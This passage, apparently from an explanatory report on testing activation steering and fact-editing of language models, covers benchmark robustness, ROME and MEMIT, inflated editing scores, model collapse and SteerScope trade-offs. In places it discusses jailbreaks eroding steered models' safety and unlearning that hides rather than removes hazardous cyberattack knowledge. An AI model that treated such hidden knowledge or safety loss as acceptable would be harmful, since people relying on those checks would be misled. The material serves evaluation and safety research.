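An edit can also stop working when the instructions around a question change. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, a benchmark from March 2026, choose one strength for each method and model and keep it for every later test. This is closer to normal use, where nobody adjusts the strength for each prompt. They change the conditions in six ways:

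- add a rule that may conflict with the steering, such as always taking the side of humans
- add a role or setting, such as an evaluation by an AI governance body
- relabel the options from A and B to 1 and 2
- translate the questions into Chinese
- encode the questions in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters, digits and symbols
- rebuild the steering vector from only 5% to 15% of the original examples

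All the tasks are multiple choice, so they can't show whether a model would write out a harmful answer. They mainly test whether the intended effect of steering persists.

Small changes to the prompt sometimes weakened the effect of steering and sometimes strengthened it. Inference-time intervention raised Llama-2-7B's average probability of the target answer on hallucination questions from 0.59 to 0.83, but relabelling the options and adding a role each reduced it to 0.68. In a larger Llama model steered with Contrastive Activation Addition, adding a role raised the probability of the target answer on refusal questions from 0.75 to 0.86.

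Ding and colleagues combine the results into three pass-or-fail tests. Steering must have a strong and stable effect on normal prompts, general ability may fall by no more than 2 percentage points, and the probability of the target answer must stay at 80% or more of its normal value under the worst condition. They report results on all three tests for refusal questions, using two methods in each of four models. All eight combinations failed the test on normal prompts, partly because its threshold was high. One raised the probability from 0.65 to 0.77, a gain of 0.12, but the test required 0.15.

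Only the combination of Contrastive Activation Addition and Gemma-7B passed the worst-condition test, and that pass means little. Its probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48 with Base64, which is 83% of the normal value but no better than the 0.5 expected from guessing between two options. It passed because its normal value was the lowest of the eight combinations, which left less room for a fall. Llama-2-7B with the same method fell from 0.77 to 0.51 and failed, although it ended slightly higher than Gemma-7B.

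Every steered model in these comparisons scored close to 0.5 with Base64. The models may have been unable to decode the questions, in which case the scores are weak evidence about steering. An evaluator can test this by giving the unedited model the same altered prompts and measuring how much steering adds to its score.

### Safety constraints and conditional steering

One possible remedy is to build safety into the edit, as Goyal and Daumé did by including refusals of harmful requests in the training examples. They also ran four of the methods without those examples. The table gives averages over the four models, calculated from their results, in percentage points:

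| Method | Fall in safety with jailbreaks: unconstrained | Constrained | Gain in ORBench requests answered: unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 18 | 19 | 24 | 25 |
| Linear classifier | 18 | 16 | 22 | 28 |
| Trained vector | 23 | 12 | 30 | −1 |
| ReFT-r1 | 17 | 17 | 22 | 21 |

The constraint made little difference to three of the methods. It roughly halved the damage from the trained vector but also removed the benefit on ORBench. Partial orthogonalisation, which has a constraint built in, had the best balance, with an average gain of 35 points and a fall of 14, which is still a substantial loss of safety.

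Another remedy is conditional steering, which applies the edit only to prompts that seem to need it. Siu and colleagues compare each prompt's activation with a reference direction and steer only if the cosine similarity passes a threshold. The unedited model handles all other prompts, so the edit has no side effects on them.

Steering only the prompts selected by a threshold usually gave a better balance between the intended effect and side effects than steering every prompt at the most effective setting. For suppressing refusal, it was as effective and had much smaller side effects. It worked less well for bias, because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold, and the edit was applied too often.

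Conditional steering didn't remove all side effects. When Siu and colleagues used it to stop Llama-3.1-8B from contradicting supplied texts, the model began to comply with some harmful requests, became much more biased and did worse on moral judgement.

Neither study tested conditional steering against jailbreaks. Siu and colleagues used plain harmful requests, and Goyal and Daumé steered every prompt. A jailbreak that makes a harmful request resemble a harmless one could also cause errors in the check that determines when to steer.

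### Checks before an edited model is used

The team should fix the method and strength first, then give the edited and unedited models the same prompts and let them answer in free text. A reasonable set of checks is:

1. **Plain harmful requests.** Someone should read a sample of the answers, since automatic scores can mistake broken text for either compliance or safety.
2. **The same requests with jailbreaks.** The team should keep these prompts out of the process of building and tuning the edit. Goyal and Daumé warn that tuning against known jailbreaks may not protect a model from new ones.
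3. **Harmless requests that look dangerous.** These show whether the edit has made the model refuse too much.
4. **Altered versions of normal prompts.** These should include different roles and formats, irrelevant documents, and the languages that users will write in.
5. **Other safety behaviours.** Flattery, moral judgement and bias are good places to start, given how much some of them shifted in SteeringSafety.
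6. **The condition, if steering is conditional.** The team should count how often the edit is applied when it shouldn't be, and repeat the other checks on prompts that trigger it.

Detecting rare failures requires large tests. If a model refuses all 100 harmful requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be about 3%, because a model with that rate would refuse all 100 independent requests about 5% of the time. If it refuses all 1,000 requests in a larger test, the rate could still be about 0.3%.

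Combining a few jailbreaks with many requests makes a test look larger than it is. Goyal and Daumé use 2,500 prompts, but these contain only 25 different jailbreaks. If an edit made one of those jailbreaks go from never working to always working, the average safety score would fall by only 4 points, so the team should also report results for each jailbreak separately.

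## Testing edits to the weights

Weight edits that correct facts have a narrower target than most steering, often a single statement such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle". Their typical side effects are changes to other facts and, in bad cases, collapse of the whole model. Researchers have developed separate tests for these edits, but the standard tests from 2022 made the edits look much safer and more successful than they were.

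### How ROME rewrites a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats the last matrix in an MLP as a store of keys and values. The key is the list of numbers that enters the matrix, and the value is the list that comes out. When the model processes "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject, and the value adds the model's stored information about it to the residual stream.

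To find out which MLPs matter, Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, complete 1,000 factual statements. They added random noise to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one activation at a time. Restoring the layer 15 activation at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. MLPs in the middle layers contributed most of this effect, so ROME edits one of them.

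Moving the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** The model reads "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random openings. The average input to the matrix at the subject's last token is the key, k\*.
2. **Find the value.** Gradient descent searches for an output vector, v\*, that makes the model say the Space Needle is in Paris. It also keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
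3. **Change the matrix** so that it turns k\* into v\*.

The formula for the third step is

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

W is the original matrix and Wk\* is its old output for the key, so v\* − Wk\* is the change the edit has to make to that output. The symbol ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. C is the covariance matrix of the keys, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. It shows how large each entry of a key usually is and which entries vary together. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C.

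Like any rank-one edit, this one affects other inputs as well. For an input x, the output changes by the intended change, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by

s(x) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹x) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

For the key itself, s is 1. For an unrelated input it should be close to zero, but nothing in the formula guarantees that.

For example, if keys are two numbers long, the Space Needle's key could be k\* = (0.6, 0.8), with an intended change of (2, −4). An unrelated input x = (1, 0) overlaps with that key by k\*·x = 0.6. If C is the identity matrix, then s(x) = 0.6/1 = 0.6, so the output for x moves by (1.2, −2.4), 60% of the change intended for the Space Needle.

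Real keys vary more in some directions than in others. Suppose the first entry is typically three times as large as the second, so that C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

| Input | Share of the change, C = identity | Share of the change, C with 9 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8), the edited key | 100% | 100% |
| (1, 0), along the common direction | 60% | 10% |
| (0, 1), along the rare direction | 80% | 118% |

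Because of the covariance matrix, the edit has less effect along directions that ordinary text uses heavily and more along those it seldom uses. This keeps the total disturbance to stored values as small as possible, but the edit can change the output for an unusual input even more than for the input it targets. A test of well-known facts might miss such inputs.

MEMIT, a later method from 2022, extends ROME by spreading the change over several MLP layers, and can insert thousands of facts at once.

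### The standard scores

Meng and colleagues also built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. False statements make it easy to see that a new answer comes from the edit and not from training. They calculate five scores:

| Score | How they calculate it |
|---|---|
| Success | Share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one |
| Paraphrase | The same, with the prompt reworded |
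| Neighbouring facts | Share of prompts about similar subjects for which the old answer, still correct there, is more probable than the new one |
| Fluency | Entropy of the two-word and three-word sequences in text the model writes about the subject |
| Relevance | Similarity between the words in that text and those in reference texts about things that really have the new property |

The results below are for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights. Ordinary fine-tuning trains one layer on the new fact, and constrained fine-tuning also limits how much each weight can change.

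| Score | Unedited | Fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 16.3 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| Paraphrase | 18.6 | 96.6 | 47.9 | 99.1 |
| Neighbouring facts | 83.0 | 10.3 | 78.6 | 78.9 |
| Fluency | 621.8 | 387.8 | 622.8 | 620.1 |
| Relevance | 29.8 | 24.6 | 35.5 | 43.0 |

The scores detect crude failures. Fine-tuning inserted every fact, but the model then also gave the new answer to most questions about similar subjects, and its text became repetitive. ROME looks almost free of side effects, with a loss of about 4 points on neighbouring facts.

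However, each score misses some failures. The success score checks only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.02 after the edit and "Seattle" has 0.01, the edit counts as a success, although the model will almost certainly write something else. The neighbouring-facts score checks only whether the correct answer is still more probable than the edit's new answer, so it misses a shift towards any third answer. The paraphrase score covers other wordings of the fact but not its consequences.

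The fluency score detects repetition and little else. A text of nine different words contains eight different two-word sequences, which gives an entropy of log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Three words repeated three times give about 1.56 bits. Shuffling the nine different words into nonsense changes neither the entropy nor the type-token ratio. The relevance score also ignores word order, so "The Space Needle is not in Paris" would score about as high as "The Space Needle is in Paris".

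Fifteen volunteers compared text from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning, using 50 inserted facts. They were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact. But they found it somewhat less fluent, even though the two methods had almost the same entropy, which was the fluency score.

### Neighbouring facts after a mention of the edit

Prompts about neighbouring facts normally leave out the edited subject. This makes the test easy to pass, because the edit acts most strongly when that subject appears in the text. In a conversation, a user may well mention an edited subject, such as the Space Needle, and then ask about something else.

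Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, therefore put the edited statement in front of each prompt. After an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome, for example, a question about another Paris landmark would follow the sentence "The Louvre is in Rome." These are the shares of prompts for which GPT-J still preferred the correct answer:

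| Model | Edit not mentioned | Edit mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

The unedited model also does worse when the prompt mentions the edit, perhaps because models tend to repeat an answer they have just read. ROME therefore causes only part of the fall from 79% to 33%. Compared with the unedited model on the same prompts, ROME lowers the score by 4 points without the mention and 30 points with it. MEMIT lowers it by 1 and 23 points, and constrained fine-tuning by 4 and 9. MEMIT thus has the smallest side effects when prompts don't mention the edit, and constrained fine-tuning has the smallest when they do. However, constrained fine-tuning is also much worse at handling paraphrases.

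Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues call the problem "loud facts". A small GPT-2 model with the Louvre edit completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome" when the prompt also mentioned the Louvre. The ROME edits that made a Llama model keep bringing up Albania may have had a similar effect.

Mentioning the subject also made words related to Rome, such as "Vatican", more likely. A comparison of "Paris" and "Rome" can't detect that, so Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues added a measure that covers every possible next token, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

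KL = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / P\*(w))

Here P(w) is the probability of token w in the unedited model and P\*(w) is its probability in the edited one. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. Here is an invented example for a question about the Eiffel Tower:

| Next token | Unedited | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Rome | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Vatican | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Anything else | 0.25 | 0.10 |

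The edited model passes the neighbouring-facts test because "Paris" is still more likely than "Rome", although its most likely answer is now "Vatican". Treating the last row as one token gives a KL divergence of about 0.47. In GPT-J edited with ROME, mentioning the edit in the prompt raised the average divergence about fivefold.

### Comparing the model with its former self

Other tests compare the edited model's answers on unrelated facts with answers from a dataset, which only works if the model knew those facts before the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* by asking an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 questions from zsRE, a common dataset for testing edits. When another model compared its answers with the dataset's, only about 33% agreed.

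They then scored the unedited model with two standard measures. Exact matching requires every token of the dataset's answer, so it gave the model almost no credit even for facts it knew. Token matching, which counts the share of answer tokens that the model predicts correctly, had the opposite weakness:

| Questions | Exact matching | Token matching |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer agrees with the dataset | 0.5% | 40.6% |
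| Model's answer disagrees | 0% | 37.6% |

An edit could erase the model's knowledge of these facts and hardly change either score. The exact-matching score is already close to zero, and the token-matching score is nearly as high for facts the model doesn't know as for those it does.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether such scores respond to a setting that is supposed to protect other facts. Many editing methods choose the change Δ to the matrix W with a formula of the form

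Δ = (M − WK)Kᵀ(KKᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys for the facts to edit, and the columns of M are the outputs wanted for them. K₀ holds keys for facts to preserve. λ sets how much weight those keys get, and raising it makes the edit weaker but more specific. For one edited key of length 1, with K₀K₀ᵀ equal to the identity matrix, the key's output changes by 1/(1 + λ) of the intended amount. At λ = 0.25 that is 80%, and the output for an unrelated input whose overlap with the key is 0.6 changes by 48% of the intended amount, compared with 60% at λ = 0.

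A good measure of specificity should therefore improve as λ rises, but the existing scores improved only weakly. Measures that compare the model's next-token probabilities before and after the edit followed λ much more closely, and they don't require a dataset of correct answers.

A before-and-after comparison counts any change as damage, even when a wrong answer becomes right. Liu and colleagues compare probabilities only at the end of the question, just before the model starts its answer. An edited model could begin normally and get stuck repeating itself ten words later without affecting this measure, so the measure can't replace reading what the model writes.

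### What else should change

Some other facts should change along with the edited one. If a model learns that Lionel Messi has moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, it should also stop saying that he lives in France. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these consequences ripple effects. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, has 5,000 edits and six kinds of test. One edit gives the musician Prince an invented sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

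| Test | What should be true after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe |
| Facts about the new answer | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Facts that lead to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, include Carminowe |
| Other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
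| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Other facts about the subject | Prince's mother is still the same person |

The first four rows test whether the edit changed everything it should have, and the last two test for side effects. A single average over all six wouldn't show whether a low score came from an incomplete edit or from side effects. An edit that made the model mention Carminowe whenever Prince came up could still do well on the first four.

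Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods usually changed the targeted fact but did poorly on most of the six tests. Larger models handled the consequences of an edit better, while edits to well-known subjects caused more logical errors. Putting the new fact in the prompt of the unedited model gave the best results, but they were still far from perfect.

Part of the failure comes from ROME's design, which stores a fact under its subject. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" therefore need separate edits. A question about Seattle's landmarks may not contain the words "Space Needle", and without them the model may never activate the edited key.

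When an edit makes a model state something false, it isn't always clear which other facts should change. Cohen and colleagues argue that moving Rome to France would change the language spoken there, but one could equally imagine a French city where people speak Italian. They limit the problem by using fixed logical rules and testing only facts within two steps of the edit. A team correcting a real error has an easier task, because it can look up what else is true.

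### Answers supplied during the test

The success scores were also inflated. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six methods to insert the right answers to questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. When the edited models answered these questions in the usual way, they were right only 38.5% of the time on average, whereas earlier tests had suggested about 96%.

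One cause of inflated scores was teacher forcing, in which the test gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer before it predicts each new one. Suppose the right answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology", with one token per word, and the edited model would have written "Stanford University" on its own. It gets the first token wrong, but the test then supplies "Massachusetts", which makes "Institute", "of" and "Technology" easy to guess. If the model guesses all three, it scores 75% even though its own answer would have been wrong.

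A second cause was cutting off the model's output at the length of the correct answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another correctly said that April Fools' Day ends at noon on April 1st, then added that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. Cutting off the output removes the repetition and the false addition, so both answers look perfect.

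Yang and colleagues used 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B to separate the causes. Each row below adds one more change that brings the test closer to normal use. The GRACE and WISE methods keep new facts in added modules instead of overwriting existing weights.

| How the test works | Fine-tuning | ROME | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tokens supplied, output cut short, token matching | 100% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
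| Prompt also contains task instructions | 93.7% | 93.0% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| LLM judge replaces token matching | 75.1% | 78.3% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8% | 55.6% | 0% | 10.8% |

For ROME, letting the model decide when to stop accounts for more than half of the total drop in score. For GRACE, most of the drop comes from adding instructions and removing the supplied tokens. The order of the changes affects how much each one seems to matter, but in the last row no method comes close to its original score.

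The last row is a strict standard because the judge gives a single verdict on the whole output. A model that has learned the fact can still fail if it names Röntgen and then repeats itself. An evaluator can distinguish this fault from a wrong answer by marking the first answer separately from the full text. Both faults matter to someone using the model.

### Edits that break the whole model

Some ROME edits did far more damage than changing a few neighbouring facts. In 2024, *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* and studies by other teams found that a single edit could make a model collapse. The collapsed model would repeat one word endlessly, fail at ordinary tasks and lose facts inserted earlier.

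Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced these collapses to the software. The ROME formula uses the averaged key k\* throughout. The published code used it in some places, but in others it used k°, the key for the original prompt without any random openings:

Δ = (v\* − Wk°)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk°)

The denominator probably made this dangerous. In the correct formula it is computed from one key paired with itself, so it is always positive, but the faulty version pairs two different keys, and the result can be close to zero. With C as the identity matrix, k\* = (1, 0) and k° = (0.05, 1), the denominator is 0.05 instead of 1, so the update is twenty times as large for the same intended change.

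The success score couldn't reveal the fault. Multiplying the faulty Δ by k° gives exactly v\* − Wk°, so the edited matrix still turns k° into v\*, however much damage it does elsewhere. In 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the faulty version had a success score of 99.9% and the repaired version, r-ROME, had 99.7%. The size of the update was a much better warning sign. Some edits made with the faulty code had unusually large updates, while r-ROME's updates were orders of magnitude smaller. An engineer can calculate the size of each update before running any prompts.

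Gupta and colleagues then made the same 5,000 edits one after another in a single model:

| Score after 5,000 successive edits | Original code | r-ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 62.4% | 97.9% |
| Paraphrase | 59.1% | 96.2% |
| Neighbouring facts | 52.1% | 59.5% |

Since each score compares two answers, a model choosing at random would get about 50%. With the original code, the edited model did not do much better than that. With the repair, it kept nearly all of the inserted facts and much more of its general ability, as measured on four language tasks. The repair prevented sudden collapse, but the model still gradually lost other knowledge. Its score on neighbouring facts fell to 59.5%, compared with 80.6% when each edit started from a fresh model.

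Human-text perplexity can reveal a collapse too. In *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024) measured a similar quantity, the change in perplexity on sentences about unedited facts. Perplexity changed by less than 7 after one ROME edit, but after 50 edits to scattered facts it rose by 666 to 1,017, depending on which sentences they used. With MEMIT, it stayed within about 4 of its original value even after 200 edits.

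Wang and colleagues suggest testing the facts whose representations in the model are closest to that of the edited fact, since these are the most likely to change. The rank-one formula supports this, because inputs that overlap with the edited key receive more of the change. But once ROME had badly damaged the model, perplexity rose by similar amounts on sentences near the edits and far from them, so testing the nearest facts is most useful for finding mild damage.

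### A thousand edits in a row

Anyone who maintains a model will want to correct new errors as they come up. Yang and colleagues tested this by making 1,000 edits one at a time to each of three models, Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b. They used the repaired version of ROME and let the models write their own answers. The table shows averages over the models, except that MEND didn't work with Llama-3-8b:

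| Method | Inserted facts answered correctly | Score on unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 40.5% | 9.3% |
| WISE | 10.9% | 9.7% |
| GRACE | 1.8% | 100% |
| ROME, repaired | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| MEMIT | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEND | 0% | 0% |

None of these methods left the model usable after 1,000 edits. GRACE scored perfectly on unrelated facts, but the edited model hardly ever produced the new ones. Fine-tuning kept the most new facts, but the model lost nearly everything else.

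The result for ROME seems to conflict with the 97.9% success that Gupta and colleagues report after five times as many edits. They counted an edit as successful if the new answer was more probable than the old one, which is a much easier test than writing the answer out. The easier test can't fully explain the gap, because ROME scored only 3% to 11% after 1,000 edits even when Yang and colleagues supplied the correct tokens and cut the output short. The two experiments also used different models and different facts, and neither varied these one at a time. A claim that a method still works after a certain number of edits therefore means little unless it specifies the model, the dataset and the test.

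Making edits in groups helps some methods but not others. MEMIT worked best when it inserted all 1,000 facts at once and got much worse as the groups became smaller, while fine-tuning worked best with one fact at a time. No method that Yang and colleagues tested in groups reached 30% on Llama-3-8b after 1,000 edits, whatever the group size. The six methods date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may withstand more edits.

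To track how damage built up, Yang and colleagues also inserted 100 facts with MEMIT in five groups of 20 and retested every earlier group after each new one. Results for the first group were good initially but declined sharply as more edits followed. Later groups started from a lower level. An evaluator who tests only the latest edits would notice the lower starting results but miss the decline in older edits, so each round of testing should include old edits as well as new ones.

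### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Some weight edits are meant to remove knowledge, such as details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The usual test of this "unlearning" is a multiple-choice exam on the dangerous subject. If the model's score falls to the level of random guessing, the edit appears to have worked.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". They did the work for the Anthropic Fellows Program. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), they tested 23 unlearned models on 1,987 cybersecurity questions.

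In the ordinary exam, the model picks A, B, C or D. After unlearning, some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers. Of the 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they could answer before unlearning. An edit can therefore stop a model from choosing the right letter even though it can still recognise the right answer.

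When an evaluator scores the answer texts, the correct answer may come first simply because it is worded more naturally than the wrong ones. The token-matching scores from Liu and colleagues show how much credit a model can get for wording alone. An evaluator can check for this by scoring the same four answers without the question. If the correct one still comes first about as often, the result is weak evidence of what the model knows.

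Another test measures how easily the knowledge comes back. In a 2024 study, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger trained unlearned models on some of the facts they were supposed to have forgotten, then tested them on others that can't be inferred from the first set. Accuracy on those other facts recovered to 88% of its level before unlearning. Since the extra training didn't contain the answers, most of that knowledge must still have been in the weights.

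## Choosing a method and strength, and reducing side effects

Nearly every method can produce more of the target behaviour if the engineer accepts more side effects. One result per method therefore can't show which method is better, because the researchers may have set one stronger than the other. A fair comparison tests each method at several strengths and includes a prompting baseline, which means asking the unedited model for the target behaviour.

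### Trade-off curves

To draw a trade-off curve, an evaluator tests a method at several strengths and plots the side effects against the target effect. Here are invented results for two methods. The target effect is the rise in the share of answers that show the target behaviour, and the side effect is the average loss on all other tests, both in percentage points.

| Strength | Method A: target effect | Method A: side effect | Method B: target effect | Method B: side effect |
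|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 6 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 40 | 12 | 40 | 5 |
| 3 | 60 | 20 | 50 | 18 |
| 4 | 70 | 40 | 55 | 35 |

Suppose a paper ranks methods A and B by target effect minus side effect, each at its best strength. A ranks first, with a score of 40 (60 − 20) against 35 (40 − 5) for B. But a team that needs a target effect of 40 would lose 12 points with A and only 5 with B. If the team accepts a loss of up to 10 points, it can get a target effect of about 33 with A and about 44 with B, assuming straight lines between the measured strengths. A is better only for target effects above about 48.

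A prompt usually adds a single point to the plot. An edit is clearly better than the prompt if, at some strength, it has a stronger target effect without more side effects. If it has more of both, the choice depends on how much the team needs the extra effect.

### Nineteen steering methods against a prompt

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues drew such curves with a test suite called SteerScope. They compared 23 methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion weights. Nineteen of the methods steer activations, two are kinds of prompt, and the other two are LoRA and fine-tuning of the whole model. Each method had to make a model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary requests. They used 500 concepts, but only 20 for fine-tuning and 50 for the slower tests. Most of the adjustable methods ran at 14 strengths.

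SteerScope has 15 metrics:

- One measures the target effect. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, scores how clearly an answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 2.
- Eleven measure side effects: relevance, fluency, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with jailbreaks, and needless refusals.
- Three measure how well the result carries over to other languages, how many training examples a method needs, and how much the result depends on which examples it gets.

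The composite side effect is the average loss over the eleven side-effect metrics, with each loss divided by its metric's range. A composite of 0.10 means an average loss of a tenth of the range, which could come from a small loss on every metric or a very large loss on one or two.

On both models, no steering method had a larger target effect than prompting without also having a larger composite side effect. Another language model wrote the prompts, a short instruction for each concept. A-PSR, one of the strongest steering methods, learns a direction at every layer and varies the strength from token to token. At its selected strength, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. A-PSR had beaten prompting on the older combined score of concept, relevance and fluency.

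This result doesn't mean that prompting beats every steering method. A-PSR has a larger target effect, which may outweigh its drawbacks for some teams. Methods trained on examples of the desired text generally had better trade-offs than those that only compute a direction from activations, such as the difference of averages, but they can need more data. The difference of averages kept a relatively large share of its effect with only a few examples per concept, while A-PSR needed many more to approach its full effect.

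The composite weights all eleven metrics equally, but a medical company and a games studio would probably weight them differently. Yang and colleagues therefore recomputed it with a million random sets of weights, at first treating every set as equally likely. In 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger, no competing method beat prompting on both target effect and side effects. These figures fell to 89% and 92% when a few metrics had most of the weight. The result is fairly robust, but a team that cares mainly about one or two side effects should look at those metrics separately. The ranking of methods on needless refusal, for example, was quite different from the rankings on most other metrics.

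The choice of prompt matters too. SteerScope also includes a blunter prompt, which orders the model to include the concept even if it makes no sense. These are the changes for the larger model on English requests, on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Blunt prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
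| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The blunt prompt reduced relevance more than ten times as much as the tailored one. A team that compared A-PSR only with the blunt prompt could conclude that steering preserves relevance better than prompting, so it is worth testing several wordings before ruling out prompting.

Both models are small and date from 2024, and all the targets are concepts to add, a task that suits prompting. Macocco and colleagues found that steering worked better than prompting for removing something, such as toxicity. SteerScope doesn't test removal.

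### The same edits in other languages

Yang and colleagues next fixed one strength per method, chosen on English prompts, and tested it on requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared each result with the unsteered model in the same language. Here are five of the methods in the smaller model, again on scales from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept gain: English | Concept gain: other languages | Relevance loss: English | Relevance loss: other languages | Fluency loss: English | Fluency loss: other languages |
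|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

HyperSteer uses a separate network to generate a steering vector from a description of the target, and FLAS uses one to move activations in several small steps. With HyperSteer, the concept gain was almost the same in the other languages, but the loss of relevance doubled and the loss of fluency nearly tripled. An evaluator who tested only the target behaviour in Korean would miss these larger losses.

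Thirteen methods, including the prompts, LoRA and fine-tuning, worked well enough in English to make the comparison meaningful. Relevance fell further in the other languages than in English for 11 of them, and fluency did for 9. Most kept their target effect, with FLAS the clearest exception. On the larger model, relevance also fell further for 14 of 15 methods, and fluency for 10. Choosing the strength on English prompts may account for part of this, since another strength might have suited the other languages better.

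### Feature steering at its default strength

*Mind the Performance Gap* (February 2026) illustrates the risk of relying on a tool's default settings. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues tested Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a request such as "be funny" into an edit. It generates contrasting examples, finds sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them and calculates a value for each feature.

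They tried 14 such requests on 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, had to write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. GPT-4o-mini rated how well each response showed the requested behaviour and how coherent it was, both out of 5.

| Model | Method | Behaviour | Coherence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | No request | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64% |
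| 8B | Prompt | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| 8B | Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| 8B | Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 53% |
| 70B | No request | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86% |
| 70B | Prompt | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| 70B | Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |
| 70B | Both | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79% |

Auto Steer changed behaviour more than prompting did, but its accuracy was 20 percentage points lower in the smaller model and 13 points lower in the larger. The largest losses came with styles that exam answers don't normally have. Steering the smaller model to be humorous left it with an accuracy of 32% and a coherence of 1.4. Steering it to be educational left its accuracy at 25%, the level expected from guessing. Some of the lost accuracy may be due to formatting, because any response without a properly marked answer counted as wrong.

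These results don't show that feature steering is worse than prompting when both change the target behaviour equally. The prompt hardly changed the larger model's behaviour score, so it isn't surprising that it did no damage. Sprejer and colleagues tested only Auto Steer's default strength, and they acknowledge that a weaker setting might preserve more accuracy. Their results do show that engineers can't assume a vendor's default setting is safe.

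Coherence scores were only a rough indicator of lost accuracy. The correlation between coherence and accuracy across individual responses was about 0.3, so a team would need to measure both.

### When a prompt is not enough

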